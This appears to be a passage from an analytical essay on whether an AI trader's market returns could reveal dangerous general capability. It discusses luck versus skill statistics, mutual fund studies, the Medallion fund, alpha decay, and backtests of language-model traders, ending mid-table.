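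A second test in an independent market changes this a great deal, as long as skilled traders are just as likely to pass there.

| | Skilled traders | Unskilled traders | Chance of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Passed in one market | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Passed in two markets | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Passed in three markets | 51 | 1 | 98% |

A skilled trader is 16 times as likely to pass as an unskilled one, so each pass multiplies the odds of skill by 16. The chance that a trader is skilled also depends heavily on the share of all traders who are skilled, which nobody knows. If that share is one in 1,000, a trader who passes once has less than a 2% chance of being skilled, but if it is one in ten, the chance is 64%.

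Independent markets are hard to find. An AI trader that bets on technology shares and on cryptocurrency may pass in both because investors happened to be optimistic that year. A trader skilled in only one market may fail in the other, so a second pass is evidence both of broader ability and against luck.

### Records that hide a crash

Some strategies can pass all these tests without any skill. The option seller in the earlier example collects $1 a month and has a 1 in 80 chance each month of paying out $100. Suppose, more realistically, that the profit in ordinary months varies around $1 with a volatility of $1.50. If the seller is insuring other investors against a market crash and three years pass without one, the record will have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 2.3 and a t-statistic of 4, slightly better than the luckiest of 10,000 ordinary unskilled traders would have. The strategy's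 true Sharpe ratio is slightly below zero. When the crash comes, the seller loses nearly three times what they earned in those three years.

If a hundred traders all sell insurance against the same crash, they will all have excellent records until it happens, so correcting for selection wouldn't reveal this risk. Testing a trader in a second market may not help either, because a trader who insures both American and European shares will probably pass in both markets and then lose in both at once.

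The skewness and kurtosis terms in the deflated Sharpe ratio help if some large losses have already occurred. López de Prado gives the example of a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years and a few severe monthly losses. If its returns had followed a bell curve, an analyst could be 98.2% confident that the true ratio was above zero. Allowing for the losses lowers this to 91.3%, and a third year of similar results would raise it to 95.3%. But the option seller has no large losses before the first crash, so an investigator has to look at the contracts instead of the returns.

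A skilled trader can also have a losing record. A trader who buys these contracts pays $1 a month for a 1 in 80 chance of receiving $100, and so gains 25 cents a month on average. An AI that foresaw disasters better than the market might trade this way, and it would still have a 64% chance of losing $1 every month for three years.

### Luck and skill in mutual funds

Mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors, publish their returns, so economists have thousands of long records of human performance to study. Two well-known studies used these records to separate luck from skill and reached different conclusions.

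Fama and French examined 3,156 funds that picked American shares between January 1984 and September 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from the fund's returns, which left an imaginary fund with the same ups and downs but no alpha. They then drew 273 months at random, with some months repeated and others left out, and calculated each imaginary fund's t-statistic. They used the same months for every fund because funds that hold similar shares tend to be lucky at the same time. After 10,000 repetitions, they knew what the best records should look like if no fund had any alpha.

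After costs, the real funds mostly looked worse than the simulated ones. A fund that outperformed 90% of the others had a t-statistic of about 1.0, against an average of 1.3 in the simulations. Funds at this level had typically beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year for as long as they were in the data. Fama and French still concluded that most of them were lucky and had a true alpha below zero. The real funds matched the simulations only around the top 3%. Some managers in that group probably were skilled enough to more than cover their costs, but Fama and French could not tell them from the lucky ones.

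More skill appeared when fees and expenses were added back to the funds' returns. About one fund in six then seemed to have a true alpha above 1.25% a year. But the typical error in a single fund's estimated alpha was 3.4 percentage points a year, so skill of this size was nearly impossible to recognise in any particular fund.

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, were more optimistic. They studied 1,788 American funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002, and simulated each fund's luck separately. By luck alone, nine funds should have had an estimated alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 did. They estimated that half of the funds with alphas above 7% had real skill. The evidence was strongest for funds that invested in fast-growing companies, and weaker after 1990.

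To investigate the disagreement, Harvey and Liu tested both methods on simulated funds, where they knew which ones had skill. When no fund had any, the method of Kosowski and colleagues still found skill between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time, depending on the part of the ranking tested, although the false-alarm rate should have been 5%. When 5% of the funds were skilled, the Fama–French method detected that skill existed at most 15% of the time. It missed skill because of funds with very short records. A random draw could leave such a fund with only a few months of returns, which can easily produce a huge t-statistic, and this made the threshold for real funds too high.

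The Fama–French method did better when limited to funds with five full years of returns, but it still detected skill only 22% of the time. In these simulations, the best of the skilled funds averaged a t-statistic of 2.94, and the luckiest of the unskilled funds averaged 2.65. Harvey and Liu's estimate of real funds' performance falls between those of the two earlier studies.

Later evidence is closer to the pessimistic view. Alpha Architect's *Can mutual fund stars still pick stocks?* repeats the analysis of Kosowski and colleagues and gets similar results for the original years, but finds no managers skilled enough to more than cover their costs between 2003 and 2017. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to British funds and found that at least 95% of managers did no better than luck would predict, even before fees.

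These studies tested for a small edge. A much larger one would be easier to detect, even among many traders. An AI trader with a Sharpe ratio of 4 would typically need only about a year to match the luckiest of 10,000 unskilled traders. If a dangerously capable AI had an edge that large, luck would soon stop being a plausible explanation for its returns, but a speed advantage or income from selling crash insurance might still explain them.

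### Models that change faster than records grow

Even a year is a long time for an AI model, because developers often release a replacement within months. A model that trades for six months needs a Sharpe ratio of about 2.8 to have an even chance of reaching t = 2, and about 4 to have an 80% chance. Public contests such as Nof1's have been too short to detect an edge unless it was very large.

The owner of an account could keep it running and switch to each new model as it comes out. The record would then be long enough, but it would mix several models. Suppose the account used models with no skill for three years, then a new model with a Sharpe ratio of 2 for one year. The new model's t-statistic is 2, but the whole account's is only 1, so someone who looked only at the full record would miss the improvement.

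Testing a new model on old prices is quicker than waiting for a new record to build up, but it can show skill only if the model's training data did not include the outcomes. Dehkordi and colleagues could not rule this out for any model they tested, because every one was released after their data ended. In October 2026 they registered a further test that will use only news published after the models' release. This avoids the problem but requires starting a new record.

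Trading in several markets at once can save time. If the results are unrelated and the model is equally good in each market, the rule becomes

t = Sharpe ratio × √(markets × years)

A model with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 in each of 32 unrelated markets would typically reach t = 2 in six months, compared with 16 years in a single market. Few groups of 32 markets are close to unrelated, though, and running extra copies of the model in the same market adds almost no evidence of skill.

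If the model trades in only one market with a Sharpe ratio of 1, its record will typically take four years to become convincing. By then its developer will probably have retired it, and people may have been using more capable successors for years.

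## History: funds that beat the market and how their edges faded

Human professionals provide a base rate for AI traders, since they have tried for decades to earn alpha with large research budgets and strong incentives. Most trail their index. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, tracks this in its regular SPIVA scorecards. The table gives ten-year figures to December 2025 from Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty's *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*. The before-fees column covers fewer funds, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

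| What the US mutual funds invest in | Trailed their index after fees | Trailed before fees |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 86% | 78% |
| Medium-sized companies | 81% | 63% |
| Small companies | 76% | 56% |
| Small, fast-growing companies | 66% | 44% |
| High-quality bonds, medium term | 56% | 19% |

About one large-company fund in seven beat its index over ten years, and fees were not the main reason the rest fell short. Funds that bought small, fast-growing companies did better, perhaps because fewer analysts study such companies and pricing mistakes last longer. The bond funds' strong results before fees may not reflect skill, because a bond fund can beat its index by lending to riskier borrowers.

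The record looks worse over longer periods. S&P Dow Jones Indices found that 88% of large-company funds trailed the market over the 15 years to December 2023, and 93% over 20 years. A year later, its *SPIVA U.S. Year-End 2024* still found no type of fund in which a majority had outperformed over 15 years. In *Active Management's Persistent Failure*, Swedroe reports that 95.6% of funds that invest worldwide trailed over the 15 years to the end of 2025. Large-company funds did better in the first half of 2026, but 67% still trailed, according to *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026).

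S&P earns licence fees from index funds, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also applies a strict rule, explained in *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026), that counts any fund that closes or merges as a loser. Without that rule, the figures would leave out failed funds and overstate how well funds performed. But the rule also counts a fund as a loser if it was ahead of its index when it merged into another.

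S&P's headline figures also give a tiny fund the same weight as a giant one. Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley argue in a draft paper, which LeCompte summarises in *Active U.S. Funds Not Quite So Bad?*, that SPIVA understates how well active funds do. They look at the share of assets instead of the share of funds. In 2025, 82.5% of general large-company funds trailed the S&P 500, which returned 17.9%, but the funds' average return weighted by size was 19.7%. This is unusual, as Swedroe's figures for all American share funds show the size-weighted average trailing by about 1.5 percentage points a year over 20 years.

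### How often winners repeat

Funds that do well one year seldom keep doing well. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, followed the 334 large-company funds that finished 2021 in the top half of their category for four more years. Only 15 of them (4.5%) stayed in the top half every year, fewer than the 21 or so expected by chance. None of the 164 funds that started in the top quarter stayed there every year, but chance alone would also have kept fewer than one (164 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.6).

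Of the large-company funds that finished in the top half over one five-year period, 40% did so again over the next. Ganti and colleagues compare this with the 50% they would expect from chance. That comparison seems too harsh, since a quarter of the funds had closed or changed their investment style by the end of the second period. Of those that remained, 53% finished in the top half again.

Other figures in the same scorecard vary widely. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about twice the share expected by chance. But of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter over the three years to December 2022, 49% moved to the top quarter over the following three, while only 6% of the previous top quarter stayed there. Changes in which shares are popular explain this more easily than skill does. A fund that specialises in technology shares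 looks skilled for as long as those shares rise, and so would an AI trader that favoured them.

### The Medallion fund

Luck can't plausibly explain the record of the Medallion fund, which belongs to Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026) gives the fund's return since March 1988 as 66.1% a year before fees and 39.9% after. The fees are 5% of the money in the fund each year plus 44% of the profits. Most of what outsiders know about these returns comes from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, which covers the years to 2018.

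The 66.1% is probably a simple average of Medallion's yearly returns. It can't be a compound return, though people often describe it as one. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, point out that the fund started with $20 million, which would have grown to $78 trillion by the end of 2018 even at 63% a year. Its total trading profit was only a little over $100 billion. Renaissance capped the fund's size, so investors could not leave all their profits inside to compound.

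Guo and Liu calculate that an original investor's wealth grew by 31.8% a year before fees, if the profits taken out earned nothing afterwards. This is a good answer to the question of how rich Medallion could make somebody. To judge the trading, it is better to look at what Renaissance earned each year on the money that it actually had in the fund, which Guo and Liu also list:

| Period | Fund size | Average profit per year, before fees | Average yearly return, before fees |
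|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2001 | $20 million, rising to $3.8 billion | $0.5 billion | 53% |
| 2002–2009 | About $5.2 billion | $4.2 billion | 81% |
| 2010–2018 | About $10 billion | $7.1 billion | 72% |

Over the 31 years, these returns had a volatility of about 32%, which gives a Sharpe ratio of roughly 2 and a t-statistic of about 11. The luckiest of 10,000 unskilled traders would be expected to reach a t-statistic of only 3.9. The Sharpe ratio understates the fund's performance, because much of the volatility came from years when it earned more than 100%. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, the fund never had a losing year before fees, although it made almost nothing in 1989.

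The usual reward for risk doesn't explain Medallion's returns either. Cornell (2020), in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, found that the fund's beta was negative, meaning it tended to do better when the market did worse. Standard theory says investors should accept a low return from such a fund because it protects them in bad times. Cornell also compared Medallion with a hypothetical investor who timed the market perfectly. According to LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, perfect timing returned 39.8% a year and Medallion returned 63.3%. The comparison slightly favors Medallion, because the hypothetical investor had far fewer chances to bet and didn't borrow.

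Cornell concluded that no adequate explanation of the Medallion Fund's returns was consistent with investors being rational. Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund Skepticism and a Failure to Comprehend*, replied that this conclusion reveals a conceit that investing is essentially a human activity. If machines find the patterns, people may never be able to explain why they work. Calvello may be right, but an investigator who can't explain why a strategy works also has trouble identifying what ability it requires.

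### How Medallion makes money

Renaissance is secretive, but the outline of its method is known. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (2020) describes a short-term statistical strategy that trades shares, commodities, currencies and futures, with high turnover and heavy borrowing. The fund holds thousands of positions at a time, betting that some prices will rise and others will fall.

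Each bet is only slightly better than a coin flip. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who helped to run Renaissance, as saying that the firm was right 50.75% of the time. If every bet is the same size and either doubles the stake or loses it, the average gain is 1.5% of the stake, and

Sharpe ratio ≈ 0.015 × √(number of unrelated bets per year)

One bet per trading day would give a Sharpe ratio of only 0.24, while about 18,000 unrelated bets a year would give a ratio of 2 before costs. So a fund can build one of the best records in history from forecasts that would look worthless individually, if it makes enough of them and keeps its trading costs low.

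Such a method can absorb only a limited amount of money. When Renaissance roughly doubled Medallion's size around 2010, the average yearly profit rose by about two thirds. The profit rose by only an eighth compared with 2007–2009 alone, when the smaller fund averaged $6.3 billion a year. Medallion did exceptionally well in the financial crisis during those years, so the second comparison probably exaggerates the limit. Guo and Liu suspect that the fund's capacity is about $10 billion, because Renaissance kept the fund near that size for almost a decade.

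### What the same firm did for outsiders

Medallion has been closed to outside money since 1993. The funds Renaissance offers outsiders have had much more ordinary results. In the first three and a half months of 2020, as the pandemic hit the markets, Medallion gained 24%. Institutional Investor reports that the three funds for outsiders lost between 7% and 9% over nearly the same period. Cornell called the gap "really surprising" and admitted having no explanation.

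Zuckerman answered that the funds trade differently. Medallion holds its positions briefly, whereas the others look for price errors that take longer to correct. He had seen no sign of impropriety, and neither had the American financial regulator, which had spent two years in Renaissance's offices. The funds open to outsiders also had a more modest aim. Renaissance designed one of them to beat the S&P 500 by four to six percentage points a year before fees, and in April 2020 it was about four points ahead, having lost 7% while the index lost 11%.

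This contrast is a problem for the claim that trading profits reveal a dangerous AI. Medallion easily passes the first of the four steps, since its record reflects skill. It arguably passes the second, because short-term forecasting is a large part of that skill, though low trading costs must help. It fails the third, because the firm had the best short-term trading methods in the world and still did not get comparable results over longer periods in many of the same markets. Nothing suggests that its models could do anything useful outside finance, let alone plan or persuade.

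An anonymous account that earned 66% a year for three decades would fit the picture of a secret superintelligence very well. Someone who saw only the returns could not have known that they came from a group of mathematicians and computer scientists with good data. The profits did give Simons the more familiar power of wealth. According to Guo and Liu, Forbes put his fortune at $23.5 billion in November 2020, after he had given $2.7 billion to charity.

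Unlike Medallion, an AI trader built on a general-purpose model would have abilities beyond trading from the start. Those abilities would come from the model's training, however, and a Medallion-like record would add little to what direct tests could show about them.

### Funds sold as AI-driven

Funds that advertise AI to the public have had no comparable success. The best-known example is AIEQ, an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose own shares trade on a stock exchange) that started in October 2017 and used IBM's Watson to help choose American shares. By the end of 2023, it was far behind the S&P 500.

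Chen and Ren (2022), in *Do AI-powered mutual funds perform better?*, found that AI-powered funds did not beat the market but did beat comparable funds with human managers. They attributed this to lower trading costs, better choice of shares and fewer human biases, such as a reluctance to sell a losing share. Most human managers do badly, so beating them is a low bar. The AI-powered funds were also few and new, and they predate the language models that Nof1 and others have since used to trade.

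These products don't show that AI can't beat the market. Six out of seven large-company funds trail their index over ten years, whatever their method, so an AI fund that trails is typical. The products on sale are also a biased sample, because anyone with a strategy as good as Medallion's would keep it for themselves, as Renaissance did.

### Why edges fade

Alpha decay usually begins when other traders find the same pattern. They may discover it independently, notice another trader's trades or hire someone who knows the strategy. When they buy before the first trader does, the price rises earlier and less profit remains.

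In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) tracked the declining returns of a simple strategy that bought shares that had just lagged the market and sold those that had just beaten it. Before costs, its average return fell from more than 1% a day in 1995 to about 0.1% a day in 2007. Funds could make up for thinner profits by borrowing more, but this made it dangerous for many of them to hold the same positions. In August 2007, many funds with similar holdings lost heavily within a few days. Khandani and Lo suspected that one large fund's hurried selling had moved prices against others with the same positions and forced some of them to sell too.

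Edges also disappear when conditions change, even if nobody copies them. One of Renaissance's funds for outsiders was supposed to be unaffected by the market's movements. In 2020 the firm said in a filing that its models for estimating beta "have not performed as expected" in recent volatile markets. The relationships it had measured in calmer years no longer held.

Swedroe, who argues for index funds, puts the share of funds with statistically significant alpha at under 2%, down from about 20% when the investment writer Charles Ellis studied the question decades ago. Part of the decline comes from more competition to trade against fewer careless investors, and part comes from a change in how economists measure skill. Swedroe points out that they now count some of what they once called skill as a reward for known kinds of risk, so a fund can lose its alpha without any change in its returns.

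### Measuring the effect of publication

Researchers can measure alpha decay using patterns published in academic journals, because the publication dates are known. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) collected 97 variables that published studies had found to predict differences between shares' returns. For each variable, they constructed a hypothetical portfolio that bought the shares with the best predicted returns and sold those with the worst. They compared its returns in three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

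Returns from the patterns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication, than in the original data. A pattern that had earned 10% a year would therefore earn 7.4% until publication and 4.2% after it. The first drop happened before most investors could have read the study. It is roughly what one would expect if some of the original pattern was luck, since researchers publish the patterns that look strongest. McLean and Pontiff treat this drop as an upper limit on the effect of luck, because a few traders may have known of the pattern already. They attribute the further drop after publication to investors who learned about the pattern from the study and traded on it.

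Their other results fit that explanation. The patterns that had looked the most profitable declined the most. More profit remained in shares that were risky or expensive to trade, where exploiting a pattern is harder. And after a pattern was published, the portfolio based on it began to move more closely with portfolios based on other published patterns, as it would if the same investors were trading on all of them.

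Later work disputes how general the decline is. *The Existence and Persistence of Financial Anomalies* (2019) reports that many patterns published between 1988 and 1999 still earned statistically significant excess returns afterwards, that trading costs did not eliminate these returns, and that they were larger outside the United States. The continued returns are compatible with McLean and Pontiff's findings, since a return can halve and still be significant. The larger returns abroad are harder to reconcile with a general decline. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, examined 241 patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to trading keep other markets partly separate, so a widely known pattern can survive where few people can exploit it.

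An AI trader might earn alpha for years in a small foreign market by applying methods from old journals. That would take competence, but knowledge of the methods would be ordinary for any model trained on the finance literature.

### Skill that does not show in returns

Investors can also make a fund's alpha disappear by giving it too much money. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) presents a model in which managers differ in skill but their investors earn no alpha. Franzoni's lecture notes, *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026), list this model under the heading "Efficiently Inefficient".

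In a simplified version, a manager's alpha before fees falls in a straight line as the fund grows:

alpha before fees = a − b × size

Here *a* is what the manager could earn on the first dollar, and *b* measures how quickly good opportunities run out. Nobody knows *a* at first, so investors learn about it from the returns. When a fund does well, they conclude that the manager is probably skilled and send more money. They stop when the alpha has fallen to the level of the fee, because at that point the fund is no better for them than an index fund. Its size is then

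size = (a − fee) / b

Suppose one manager can earn 6% on the first dollar and another 3%. Each loses one percentage point of return for every $100 million in the fund, and both charge 1%. The better manager ends up with $500 million and the other with $200 million. Investors in both funds earn zero alpha after fees. The difference in skill appears only in the managers' income, which is $5 million a year for the first and $2 million for the second.

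The better manager could earn even more by charging 3%. The fund would shrink to $300 million, but the fees would rise to $9 million, the most this manager can make. Renaissance went further with Medallion. It charged very high fees, excluded outsiders and limited the fund's size, which kept the percentage return high. The model implies that if Renaissance had accepted everyone who wanted to invest, Medallion's return would have fallen towards that of an ordinary fund, even though Renaissance was just as skilled.

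The model can explain why winners rarely repeat even if some managers are skilled, but it fits the SPIVA figures on returns before fees badly. If investors had put the right amount of money into every fund, returns before fees would exceed the index by about the size of the fee, and most funds would beat the index before fees. Instead, 78% of large-company funds trailed it. Many of them probably have little skill and keep their investors through habit or advertising.

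The model implies that percentage return can be a misleading measure of an AI trader's ability. A better measure is the money it takes from the market each year, which is its alpha before fees multiplied by the amount it invests. A system that earns an alpha of 70% on $1 million makes $700,000. One that earns 3% on $50 billion makes $1.5 billion, and it has to find far more or far larger pricing errors to do so. This measure can still understate ability, because a capable system with a small account can't take much from any market.

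### One edge or many

Capacity and decay together limit what a single discovery is worth. Suppose that an AI trader finds a pattern that would earn 20% a year on the first dollar, and that every $10 million traded lowers the return by one percentage point. The profit is largest when the AI trades $100 million, which earns 10%. Suppose also that the edge has a half-life of one year, so the 20% falls to 10% after a year and 5% after two. The AI reduces its trading as the edge fades:

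| Time since discovery | Return on the first dollar | Best amount to trade | Return on that amount | Rate of profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $100 million | 10% | $10 million |
| 1 year | 10% | $50 million | 5% | $2.5 million |
| 2 years | 5% | $25 million | 2.5% | $0.6 million |
| 3 years | 2.5% | $12.5 million | 1.25% | $0.2 million |

The profit falls by three quarters each year, because both the return and the amount worth trading halve. Over its life the edge earns about $7.2 million, of which $5.4 million comes in the first year. If the AI kept trading $100 million, it would be losing money after 12 months.

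To keep earning $7.2 million a year, the AI has to find a new edge of the same quality every year. Its record might look as smooth as that of a trader whose single edge never faded, but it would reflect a different ability. That trader's edge may rest on something rivals can't copy, such as a faster connection or a cheaper source of data. Each further year of profit from it makes luck a less likely explanation but shows almost nothing about what else the trader can do.

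Repeatedly finding new edges in unrelated markets as old ones fade is better evidence of general ability. For example, an AI trader might profit from coffee prices one year by working out how a crop disease will spread, from drug company shares the next year by spotting weaknesses in the companies' trials, and then from shipping contracts by anticipating a dispute over a canal. Each of these edges requires different knowledge.

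Success in several markets is stronger evidence of an AI's general ability when those markets require different knowledge. Medallion traded shares, commodities and currencies, and its researchers probably sustained its returns for 31 years by replacing edges as they faded. But the same kind of statistical search can find patterns in all three, since each has a list of past prices. People also directed Medallion's search. Before crediting an AI with general ability, an investigator would need to know who thought of looking in each new place, which a record of returns doesn't show.

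## Tests of AI traders on past market data

A new AI trader has no track record, so researchers usually start with a backtest on past prices. Walsh (2025), in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, describes how Ed deHaan, an accounting professor at Stanford, and three colleagues had an AI adjust the portfolios of about 3,300 American mutual funds between 1990 and 2020. The managers had earned an alpha of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI's changes added another $17.1 million, and it beat 93% of the managers. The team spent a year looking for a mistake and found none.

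### A narrow AI with public data

The AI in the Stanford study was a random forest, not a language model, according to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025). A random forest combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. The researchers retrained the model every year as more data became available. It learned how 170 variables, all from public sources, related to later returns. The variables ranged from interest rates to the tone of companies' earnings calls.

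Each quarter the AI sorted shares into ten groups by expected return. It replaced holdings it expected to do badly with similar shares that looked better, or with an index fund if a holding looked particularly bad. It changed roughly half of the holdings each quarter while keeping the fund's risk and number of shares about the same. The researchers then reset the portfolio to the manager's actual holdings and started again.

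The AI mostly used simple variables, such as company size and trading volume, but combined them in complex ways. DeHaan's team had expected it to rely on sophisticated variables. DeHaan's explanation for the AI's results is that public information is expensive to process, even when anyone can download it. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that some profit has to remain for whoever pays for research.

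The study gave the AI to one fund at a time, in a market where nobody else had it. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, says that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the same tool. Random forests also didn't exist in 1990, so part of the profit came from using a later invention in an earlier market. The result is good evidence that fund managers missed profits they could have made, but it is not evidence of general ability, because this AI could only rank shares.

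### What a language model remembers

Language models are trained on text written over many years, so when a researcher asks one to trade in 2000, its training data may include what happened that year. This problem, called look-ahead contamination, doesn't affect a random forest trained only on data up to 1999. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so has a practical interest in the problem, compares it in *Backtesting with LLMs* to testing a human trader, who can't honestly say what they would have done in 2016 before the Brexit vote.

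Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found a simple way to measure how much a model remembers. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, with no news at all, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers could read off how likely each answer was and calculate

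lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A lookahead propensity near 1 means that the model predicts a direction, and one near 0 means that it indicates that it does not know. On 28 July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares at one point traded about 318% higher. Given only the company's name and the date, Llama assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. Llama's average lookahead propensity fell almost to zero for dates after December 2023, when its training data ended.

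Remembering an outcome doesn't prove that a model uses the memory when it makes a forecast. To find out, Gao and colleagues had the model judge from headlines whether shares would rise, and then fitted the equation

next-day return = a + b × forecast + c × propensity + d × (forecast × propensity)

A positive *d* means that the forecasts are more accurate for the companies and dates that the model remembers, and the estimated *d* was positive. A memory one standard deviation stronger than average made the forecasts about a third more informative. The effect disappeared in 2024, after the cut-off, which makes it hard to argue that the well-remembered companies were just easier to predict.

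*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) ran five published trading systems on OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared their returns in two half-year periods in which the market rose by almost the same amount. The first period was in 2021, well inside the model's training data, and the second was in late 2024, about a year after that data ended. The systems' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period.

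The best system kept half of its return in Li, Zeng and colleagues' figures, although they describe the returns as evaporating. The comparison also can't separate memory from ordinary overfitting, because the systems' designers had developed them on older data. Another of their experiments is more direct evidence of memory. They removed important news, replaced real prices with averages or random ones, and altered other inputs. The systems still made the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time. Some predictions would have stayed the same by chance, because there are only a few possible answers, but a trader who analyses the news ought to react when it changes.

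Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a similar failure in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. A group of students in his class built a strategy that "predicted" the chipmaker Nvidia's rise in 2023 almost perfectly, but it failed as soon as they tested it on dates just past the model's cut-off. Sury thinks it is safer to ask a model about the text itself, for example whether a finance chief sounds evasive, and to test separately whether the answers predict returns. Some contamination remains, because the model may have read later articles about whether the finance chief was telling the truth.

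However, memory doesn't always improve a model's trading. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked the model GPT-5.6 Luna how particular shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance). But when the model had to forecast returns from market data, it did no better with the companies' real names than without them. Researchers therefore have to check each task for contamination rather than assume that a good backtest did or didn't come from memory.

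### Two decades and more than 100 shares

Published tests of language-model traders have often been short and narrow. Several covered less than a year and fewer than ten shares, typically famous ones such as Tesla and Amazon. A researcher who picks these companies today already knows that they did well, so the choice of shares builds hindsight into the test.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tested two well-known systems, FinMem and FinAgent, on more than 100 shares between 2004 and 2024, including shares in companies that later failed or left the stock exchange. They also repeated an earlier test on four shares over six months. FinMem's designers had reported a gain of 62% on Tesla in that period, but the repeat test produced gains of 20% with one version of GPT-4o and 5% with another. Tesla's share price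 fell by 20% over the same six months, so FinMem still did well, but its results were very unstable.

Most of the advantage vanished over the longer period. Both systems earned higher returns on Tesla than an investor who bought and held the shares, but on Netflix they earned 13% and 17% a year, compared with 24% for holding. A fairer test chose the shares at random. In that test, holding returned 6.7% a year, FinAgent returned 4.5%, and FinMem made a small loss. When the test used shares that had recently risen, FinAgent returned 14% a year, compared with 10% for holding, but its Sharpe ratio was only 0.10, compared with 0.38 for holding.

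These failures are more informative than a success would have been, because nearly all of the 20 years came before GPT-4o's training cut-off. Any contamination should have helped the AI traders, but they still did worse than a buy-and-hold investor.

Li, Kim and colleagues found that the systems were too cautious when markets rose and too bold when they fell. Wang's newer models were also too cautious in rising markets, but not really too bold in falling ones. In 2022, when the American market fell by 19%, all six lost less than the market on average, because they kept more than half of their money in cash. Their timing was poor in the crash of 2020. On average they had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February and only 14% at its lowest point in March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had raised this to only 42%.

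### Testing after the cut-off

The most obvious way to avoid contamination is to test a model only on dates after its training ended. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models this way, having them trade shares in 20 large American companies from March to June 2025. Each model started with $100,000 and received prices, company data and recent news every day. Buying equal amounts of all 20 shares and holding them returned 0.4%. Eight models did better, and five of them returned more than 2%. The best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, returned 2.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 returned 0.3%.

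The test lasted only 82 trading days. Over that period, a trader would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 on its returns above the benchmark to have an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2. Results also varied a great deal between runs of the same model. Kimi-K2 beat the benchmark by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation between its runs was 1.7 points. It lost money when the researchers gave it 30 shares to choose from instead of 20. Chen, Yao and colleagues were right to test after the cut-off, but this left them with too few months of data to show which models had skill.

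A backtest can also give an AI news from the future if a researcher matches the news to the wrong price. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the stock exchange closes. If the backtest matches news to prices by date, the AI can read the announcement and still buy at the 16:00 price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date. It lost 0.07% per trade when each headline appeared only at the minute of its publication and the rule traded at the next morning's price.

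Models that search the web are even harder to test, because a page from before the cut-off may have been updated later. FutureSearch deals with this by saving 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question when it is asked, then letting its models search only those pages.

### Hiding the names

A test can use a longer period if the model can't tell which companies and dates it is looking at. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models trade the 300 shares in China's main index of large companies from January 2024 to April 2026. The models saw prices and statistics calculated from them. Labels such as "asset_0006" replaced company names, and numbered days replaced dates.

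Hiding company names changed how the models behaved. Given real names, one model recommended an oil company as a "defensive blue-chip", although the data it was given didn't describe the company's business. Given the same numbers under a false name, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. To check whether the disguise worked, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the shares and dates. The best model got both roughly right only 1.5% of the time.

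Qwen3.6-Plus made 85.3% and Kimi-K2.6 lost 24.2%, while the index gained 36.9%. Although five of the ten models beat the index, Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, concludes from the same study that the models are not good stock-pickers. Klement bases this on Zhu and colleagues' analysis of where the returns came from.

They divided each day's return into three parts. The first is what all the shares earned in common. The second is the reward for the portfolio's style, such as favouring shares that have recently risen or whose prices swing widely. The third is alpha, the remainder that comes from picking particular shares. The table shows five of the models, with all figures in percent.

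| Model | Total return | From the market | From style | Stock-picking alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.3 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
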